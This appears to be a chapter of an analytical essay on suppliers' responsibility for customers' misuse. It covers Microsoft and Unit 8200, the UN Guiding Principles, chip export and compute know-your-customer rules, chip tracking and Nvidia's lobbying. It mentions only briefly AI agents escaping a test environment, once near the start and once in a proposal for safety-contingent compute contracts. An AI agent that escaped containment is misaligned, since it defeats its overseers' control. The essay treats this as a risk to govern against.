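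A supplier's engineers who work inside an AI laboratory have the weakest claim to ignorance, because they see what the customer is trying to do and succeed only when its system works better. What they work on also matters. Speeding up training advances the developer's project, while helping the laboratory keep its agents inside a test environment makes that project safer. Both kinds of work are tailored to a single customer, but critics who fear what that customer is building should want more of the safety work.

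## Microsoft withdraws service from an Israeli military unit

Cisco and the makers of the chips in Xinjiang sold equipment they could not easily take back. Microsoft rents out computers in its own data centres, so it could still cut off service when journalists reported in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit was using those computers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Seven weeks later, it switched off some of the unit's services. Microsoft said it had not known what the unit was storing, so the case tests the premise that suppliers cannot know what their customers are doing.

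### The reports of August 2025

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli army, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* came from a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The article drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

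The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep the calls of millions. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then worked together daily. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

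Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, it searched the recordings for an excuse.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The army said it acted within international law. It later added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

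### Two reviews and a partial withdrawal

Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. In April 2025, one of them interrupted a speech at the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebration, and Microsoft fired that employee and another protester, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. In August, protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond and broke into the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four workers over that summer's protests, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

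In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms of service. On 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's more precise allegations.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that the second review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but would continue protecting Israel and other countries in the region from cyberattacks. Microsoft later wrote more directly that some of the ministry's use had "violated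 our terms of service" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*).

Covington's findings had not changed by June 2026, when Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI. A licence contract worth about $125 million runs until 2027, according to a Middle East Eye report relayed in Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*. Microsoft had ended one unit's access to some services, but rights groups complained in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* that it had not said which.

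According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after investigators from headquarters examined whether his office had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Protest organisers still want Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Shareholders are due to vote on 8 December on a proposal that Microsoft report how well its human rights checks work. The proposal won over 26 percent of the vote in 2025, and the board again recommends rejecting it, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie*.

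### What customer privacy hid

Smith wrote that the reviewers read Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft never opened the ministry's files. The company's records could show how much storage the ministry used, where that storage was and which AI services the ministry bought, but not what anybody said in a recording. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

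That rule also protects a hospital's patient records and a newspaper's notes on its sources, and a cloud company that searched all its customers' files for wrongdoing would itself be carrying out mass surveillance. But the rule makes a finding of "no evidence" much less reassuring. When Microsoft cleared itself in May, it had not looked at the data and had relied partly on what its employees chose to tell it.

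Some of those employees may have known a lot. A source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told the exact details of the data, but knew it was audio and that the army had run out of space, which made it "pretty clear" what the data was. The Institute for Human Rights and Business article *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

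If the anonymous source is right, customer privacy explains only part of Microsoft's ignorance. Headquarters could have questioned its own staff more closely without opening customer files, and it could have asked the customer. The unit, whose job is interception, reportedly told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, which gave the company an obvious reason to ask what that data was before signing. The unit might have lied or refused to answer, but even a refusal would have been informative. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) argues that years of reports about Israel's occupation had given the company ample reason to make closer checks.

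Microsoft now promises better reviews before it signs national security contracts, a way for employees to report concerns anonymously, and a closer look at security clearances in some countries. Clearances matter because employees who hold them may be forbidden to tell their managers what they have seen.

Journalists uncovered the misuse in this case, but a supplier can't count on that. The recordings had been on Azure since 2022, and they became public knowledge three years later because people leaked documents and talked to reporters. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group that published a shareholder proposal on the subject, stresses that the Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own checks, found the misuse.

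### Why renting differs from selling

Suppose a garage supplies a van in January and learns in June that the customer has been using it to carry stolen goods. If the garage sold the van, it helped only in January, before it knew about the stolen goods. If it rents the van out by the week, it helps the thief again every week, and from June onwards it does so knowingly. Not knowing at the time of sale can excuse a seller permanently, but it excuses a rental company only until the company finds out, or should have found out, how the van is being used.

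Microsoft had notice of the allegations by 6 August 2025 at the latest. It took nine days to announce the second review and another 41 to switch anything off. Some delay was reasonable, since a company that cut off customers over one newspaper article would sometimes cut off innocent ones. But Microsoft kept serving the unit while it investigated. A cloud provider could reduce this problem by freezing the disputed service during a short investigation, though a freeze would also punish a customer who turned out to be innocent.

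A company that rents out computing can also see more of how it is used than a company that sells it. Microsoft said in May that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and any seller is in the same position after a sale. In its own data centres, Microsoft at least had the storage figures and the bills.

Finally, a cloud provider, like a landlord, can end a customer's access. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, calls this power a "kill switch" and argues that courts and governments often fail to restrain surveillance in wartime, so the companies that host it may be the only outside check. He also worries that security agencies may stop relying on foreign companies that can cut them off, and he finds it unclear where a company should draw the line. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to a surveillance programme,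 should also worry about the government's use of Word and Excel. One answer is that storage was essential to keeping millions of calls, while a word processor contributes very little to that.

### Where the recordings went

The unit seems to have moved its data out of the Netherlands before Microsoft withdrew service. In a Guardian passage that Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military* reprints, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham wrote that the collection amounted to as much as 8,000 terabytes and that the unit appeared to have moved it within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told them that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the Guardian, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The letter that Access Now published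 alleges that Microsoft helped move the data to Israel. Nobody has publicly confirmed where the data is now.

According to Berger, military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up the data and that the army had lost no operational capability. The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but the early move makes their claim believable. If it is true, the surveillance continued without Microsoft, and a substitute quickly replaced nearly everything the company withdrew. Recordings are easy to copy, and many companies sell storage. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that the unit would have paid much less for its own servers, although others said that military servers alone could not hold so much data.

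Withdrawal may also have sent the customer to less demanding suppliers. Some Israeli defence agencies have moved cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), those two companies hold the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Nimbus, and agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep the government's data out of foreign regulators' reach. When the digital rights group EFF asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises, neither gave a substantive answer.

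Microsoft's decision could still influence other suppliers. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed it as a strong signal to companies. So far, there is more evidence that the customer has changed suppliers than that other suppliers have followed Microsoft.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly, but many large companies, including Microsoft, say they follow them. The Principles distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved in a harm:

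| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | A factory owner locks the fire exits | Stop, and remedy the harm |
| Contributing | A retailer brings forward a deadline, knowing that the factory will force its staff to work all night | Stop its own part, use its leverage over the factory, and help remedy the harm |
| Directly linked | A factory breaks its contract by giving a retailer's embroidery to child workers | Use its leverage over the factory |

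Leverage here means the ability to change what the wrongdoer does. A company with too little leverage should try to get more, for example by joining with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account whether doing so would itself harm people. If it continues the relationship, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. The more severe the harm, the sooner the company needs to see a change.

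Using leverage before leaving makes sense because a company usually loses its influence when it leaves. The danger is that, if the relationship is profitable, the company can keep "using leverage" for years without leaving.

John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, later described a continuum between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how well it responded. A company that is only linked to a harm can therefore become a contributor if it learns of the harm and does nothing.

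### Applying the Principles to Microsoft

Unit 8200 intercepted the calls and decided how to use them, so Microsoft did not cause the surveillance. By Microsoft's account, it sold ordinary services to a customer that broke its terms. That would make Microsoft directly linked to the surveillance, like the retailer whose factory broke the contract.

The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft contributed. Engineers who build a customised area for an intelligence unit enable what the unit does there. IHRB, citing the Guardian, adds that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units about 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war. If these reports are accurate, contribution is the better description even if nobody at headquarters knew what the recordings contained, because Microsoft should have asked.

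The choice matters because only a company that caused or contributed to a harm has a duty to help remedy it. Microsoft does not say in its final summary which description fits its conduct, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice criticises the summary for not mentioning remedy.

Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. But neither Smith's message nor the summary mentions asking the unit to delete the recordings or stop collecting them. Microsoft had leverage, since the ministry also depended on it for Windows and Office. An army at war might well have refused such a request, but by September the recordings had apparently left Microsoft's servers, which would have ended its control over their storage.

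### Chip sellers and data-centre landlords

The Principles cover both potential and actual harms. Under them, companies should deal first with the most severe harms and those that could not be remedied later. The Principles clearly apply to a developer whose model helps police hunt dissidents. The danger from superintelligence would rank very high for severity, but the Principles provide no method for settling the dispute about its probability.

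A company that sells standard chips through a cloud provider is normally only directly linked to what a developer does with them, and its leverage comes from the next order of chips. Nvidia is closer to contributing when its engineers speed up a laboratory's models or when it helps pay for the laboratory's computers.

A landlord that rents a data centre to a developer may also at first be only linked to the harm the developer causes. If it learns of a serious harm and keeps the computers running without trying to change anything, it becomes a contributor. Under the Principles, it should first make demands, such as an outside audit or a halt to one dangerous project, and withdraw only if these fail. Musk has not used his right to reclaim SpaceX's computers, but it could support such demands.

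This landlord would have more leverage than Microsoft had over Unit 8200. A developer could copy its finished models to another site about as easily as the unit copied its recordings, but to run or train them there it would need thousands of chips that other customers also want. Withdrawal would also hurt the developer's customers, whereas Microsoft did not interrupt a service that the public used when it disabled the unit's storage. This landlord therefore has a stronger reason to begin with a narrower demand.

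## Proposals to make suppliers check their buyers

Microsoft, SpaceX and Nvidia each set their own conditions for customers. The last premise of the "selling shovels" argument is that limits like these should be set by law. By December 2026, American law required some suppliers to check their buyers. The checks covered where chips went and who owned the companies using them, but not whether a developer was building AI safely.

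### Why compute is practical to regulate

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why a government that wants to oversee AI might start with compute. Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. Officials can also measure it, and only a few companies control the main steps in making the chips. Governments could therefore see who is developing advanced AI and influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom".

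The measurement is simple arithmetic:

operations = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers often use for training. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 H100s will complete 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. A cloud provider doesn't know what share of the chips' top speed a customer achieves, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days can therefore complete at most about an eighth of 10²⁶ operations.

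A cloud company can use its billing records to work out how much computing a customer uses. Microsoft could not read Unit 8200's files without breaking its privacy promises, but a cloud company can count chips and hours without opening any files. The count doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. A developer could also split a large project among several cloud companies, so that each would see only a small one.

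### Checks on cloud customers

Banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the American government impose a similar duty on companies that rent out compute. The duty would apply above a threshold high enough to spare most customers, and officials would adjust the threshold as technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which could combine reports from several providers. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to build its own expertise and persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

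The US government tried two versions of this idea. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers planning training runs above 10²⁶ operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finalized either the cloud rule or a system for regular reporting.

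The government has since gone further, but only against China and other countries under American arms embargoes. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in those countries. The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

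The rule applies to both the companies that sell the hardware and those that later own it. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask a foreign data centre who its customers are and keep records of the data centre's checks on those customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Knowledge also includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

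These provisions turn something close to culpable ignorance, as Lepora and Goodin define it, into a legal standard. In the Xinjiang case, Intel and Nvidia could say they knew only that they were selling to a server company. Under the new rule, a supplier must ask about its customer's customers, and it is in a worse position if it refuses to hear the answer.

The rule's history also shows that a law can leave such a question open for a long time. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the supplier ships nothing to the customer. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate the practice. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department then issued the rule without waiting for the bill to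 pass. Suppliers asking what the law allowed would have received different answers in October and December 2026.

### TSMC and Sophgo

Chip factories face a harder version of the problem, because a customer can lie about what it has ordered. In October 2024 TechInsights, a research firm that takes chips apart, examined Huawei's Ascend 910B, a package of several chips, and found that TSMC had made one of them, according to BW Businessworld's *TSMC Halts Chip Shipments To China's Sophgo Over Huawei Link*. American rules barred Huawei from buying such chips. The chip matched a design that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese company affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines.

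TSMC notified the Taiwanese and American authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo. Reuters reported the suspension on 26 October but could not establish how the chip had reached Huawei. Sophgo said it had obeyed all laws and had never done business with Huawei, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

TSMC could have noticed some things before TechInsights did. A chip manufacturer knows who placed an order and which manufacturing process it is using, and it can find out roughly how many transistors a chip has. Since October 2023, the American government had told manufacturers to treat any product that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory as suspect, whatever the customer said about its performance.

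That warning sign had serious gaps, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later described in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could order chips just below that number and have another company package them into a more powerful product. Contracts could prevent the factory from examining the design file, and even with the file, the factory could have trouble telling how well the chip would perform. TSMC could have asked Sophgo who the chips were for, but a company secretly working for Huawei would have had a false answer ready. The ordinary checks of the time therefore probably would not have caught the order.

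Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the forbidden sales. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials paid this maximum, $252 million for shipments worth about $126 million, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). A $1 billion penalty would therefore require at least $500 million of forbidden sales.

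A cap of this kind limits how much a fine can deter. If a seller keeps a share m of the price as profit, and the government discovers a forbidden sale with probability q, the sale pays whenever

m > 2 × q

A seller with a 50 percent margin would profit on average if the government caught fewer than one forbidden sale in four. Prosecution, bad publicity or the loss of an export licence may deter a company more than the fine. A smaller fine can also deter sellers during a shortage, because they can sell the same chips to somebody else and lose almost nothing by refusing a doubtful order.

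In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the burden of proof by telling factories to presume that any chip they made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip, unless one of several exceptions applied. For instance, a factory could rely on a designer that the government had approved, or on an approved packaging company that vouched for the transistor count. For some other designers, the factory had to fill in a questionnaire on matters such as whether anyone was overpaying or had named a freight company as the final destination. It also had to report to the government every three months.

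The November 2026 rule narrowed the exceptions, so factories can no longer assume that a customer's stated specifications are correct. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*), which threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A strict presumption makes a factory more careful, but it also harms many customers who have told the truth.

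### Finding out where chips are

Checks at the time of sale don't help if the buyer resells the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require sellers of advanced AI chips to track them after export and tell the government if they suspected any had been diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a seller could comply by inspecting buildings, having companies attest to where their chips are, or having each chip signal its location.

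Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the signal could work. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds is at most 150 × t kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, and smugglers could only make the reply slower.

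The check establishes where a chip is but not who is using it, and Chinese companies can legally rent some chips in Malaysia. It also can't switch off a stolen chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify that it has a licence before connecting.

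The Act had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects were good. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a mild version 42 to 0 in March. That version did not force companies to install tracking technology and let the government waive some requirements (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). On 3 December the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

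Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence, its free software for locating chips, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia had not said what would happen to a customer that refused it, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. The condition is much clearer than Musk's, because a customer either runs the software or doesn't.

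### Contracts that depend on safety

None of these measures would stop an American developer from training a dangerous model in Texas. A supplier's contract might, if it let an outside evaluator decide when supply should stop. The supplier could withdraw computing power in stages. For example, if the evaluator found that the developer's agents could escape from a test environment, the supplier could first refuse to add computers, then suspend those used for training, while keeping the ones that serve the public running.

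A developer could still look for a supplier with easier terms. A legislature could prevent this by forbidding anyone to supply more than a certain amount of compute to a developer who lacks a certificate from an approved evaluator. Pharmacists work under a similar rule: they check that a customer has a prescription but don't repeat the doctor's diagnosis.

The certificate would address the complaint that suppliers are not competent to judge AI safety. Nvidia's knowledge of chips doesn't qualify it to decide whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with a similar weakness in factories by replacing a difficult judgment about performance with measurements the factory could make. Certificates would still require a difficult judgment from evaluators, who would need reliable tests for dangers that researchers disagree about. A poor test would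 give suppliers an excuse for selling. Governments would also need staff, and Transformer describes the resources of the bureau that enforces export controls as extremely constrained.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, shows why state involvement can help even with simple checks. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected smuggling to China and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws, and the government announced no charges in its statement about the criminal investigation. The sequence suggests that Nvidia acted because officials were asking questions, though it may also have had its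 own suspicions.

### Secrecy, private power and evasion

Checks can expose customers' secrets. Counting or locating chips reveals very little, but the November rule requires data centres to tell their suppliers about their own customers. Nvidia supplies, finances and shares revenue with some cloud companies, so a cloud company that competes with them has good reason not to show Nvidia its customer list. The government could reduce this risk by having data centres send their lists directly to officials, who would tell Nvidia only whether it may sell.

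Customers also fear that hackers might use a check to break in. To prevent this, an early draft of the Chip Security Act forbade features that would weaken security and postponed more intrusive monitoring until after a study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The objection that suppliers would become private regulators is stronger, especially if Musk or Huang is free to choose whom to supply. A statute weakens this objection because the legislature writes the test and a court can hear complaints. Suppliers would still have some of this power, because a supplier that faces a large fine for one wrong sale but no penalty for a wrong refusal will refuse too often. TSMC's pause, for example, affected makers of ordinary phone chips. A law could require suppliers to give reasons for a refusal and let the customer appeal to an official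 within a fixed time.

The official lists favour established companies too. The first list of approved designers named 33 firms, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and Cisco. The officials who chose them considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, which a new company cannot have. Other designers can apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that reporting through a few factories keeps the burden on everyone else small. Having so few factories makes compute easy to regulate, but it also makes it hard for a designer that is turned away to find another factory.

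Buyers may also move to less demanding sellers, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. The November rule limits this by applying to the chip rather than the seller, so a data centre in Malaysia can't escape it by having local owners. But it covers only advanced chips that fall under American law. Buyers can still turn to smugglers or to Huawei, although Huawei can't yet meet demand in China. They might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would help a company answer customers' questions much more than it would help one train a large model, because training needs chips that can exchange data quickly.

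### Suppliers that lobby against the rules

Nvidia has said that export policy is for the government to set, and Huang has said that safe releases need no new laws. In 2025 the company also led a campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the bill, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details (Eastland). He had told Patel in April that Nvidia already offers its newest technology to American laboratories first, so by his account Nvidia was already doing voluntarily what the bill would have required.

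Nvidia objected to remote shutdown in August 2025, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). This is a sound engineering argument against a switch that disables chips, but a much weaker one against a check that only reports where a chip is.

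The case against tracking itself came mostly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs. In March 2026 it called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives said things like "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In October Nvidia gave another reason, that smuggling was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, but those chips could still be a small share of China's computing capacity.

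A supplier can oppose a law and still think that the law should decide. Companies often know better than legislators what a rule would cost, and Nvidia had good reason to warn against kill switches. But legislators also depend on suppliers to tell them what is possible. A supplier that tells them a measure is impossible, when it knows otherwise, can't later defend itself by saying that no law required the measure. If Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia let its trade association give Congress a more pessimistic view than Nvidia's own representatives expressed in private. Nvidia would then have less right to treat the absence of a tracking law as Congress's considered judgment.

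In late 2026, Nvidia said it was open to supporting limits on exports to American adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift. It said this in the week that Huang faced three congressional committees, so it is too early to tell whether the change will last. A harder test of Nvidia's position may come in 2027 if Democrats introduce their planned bill on independent testing of AI. The bill would apply to the companies that buy most of Nvidia's chips, and Huang has said he favours outside auditors for them. Nvidia will have a stronger case for leaving limits to the law if it supports the bill than if it helps to defeat it.
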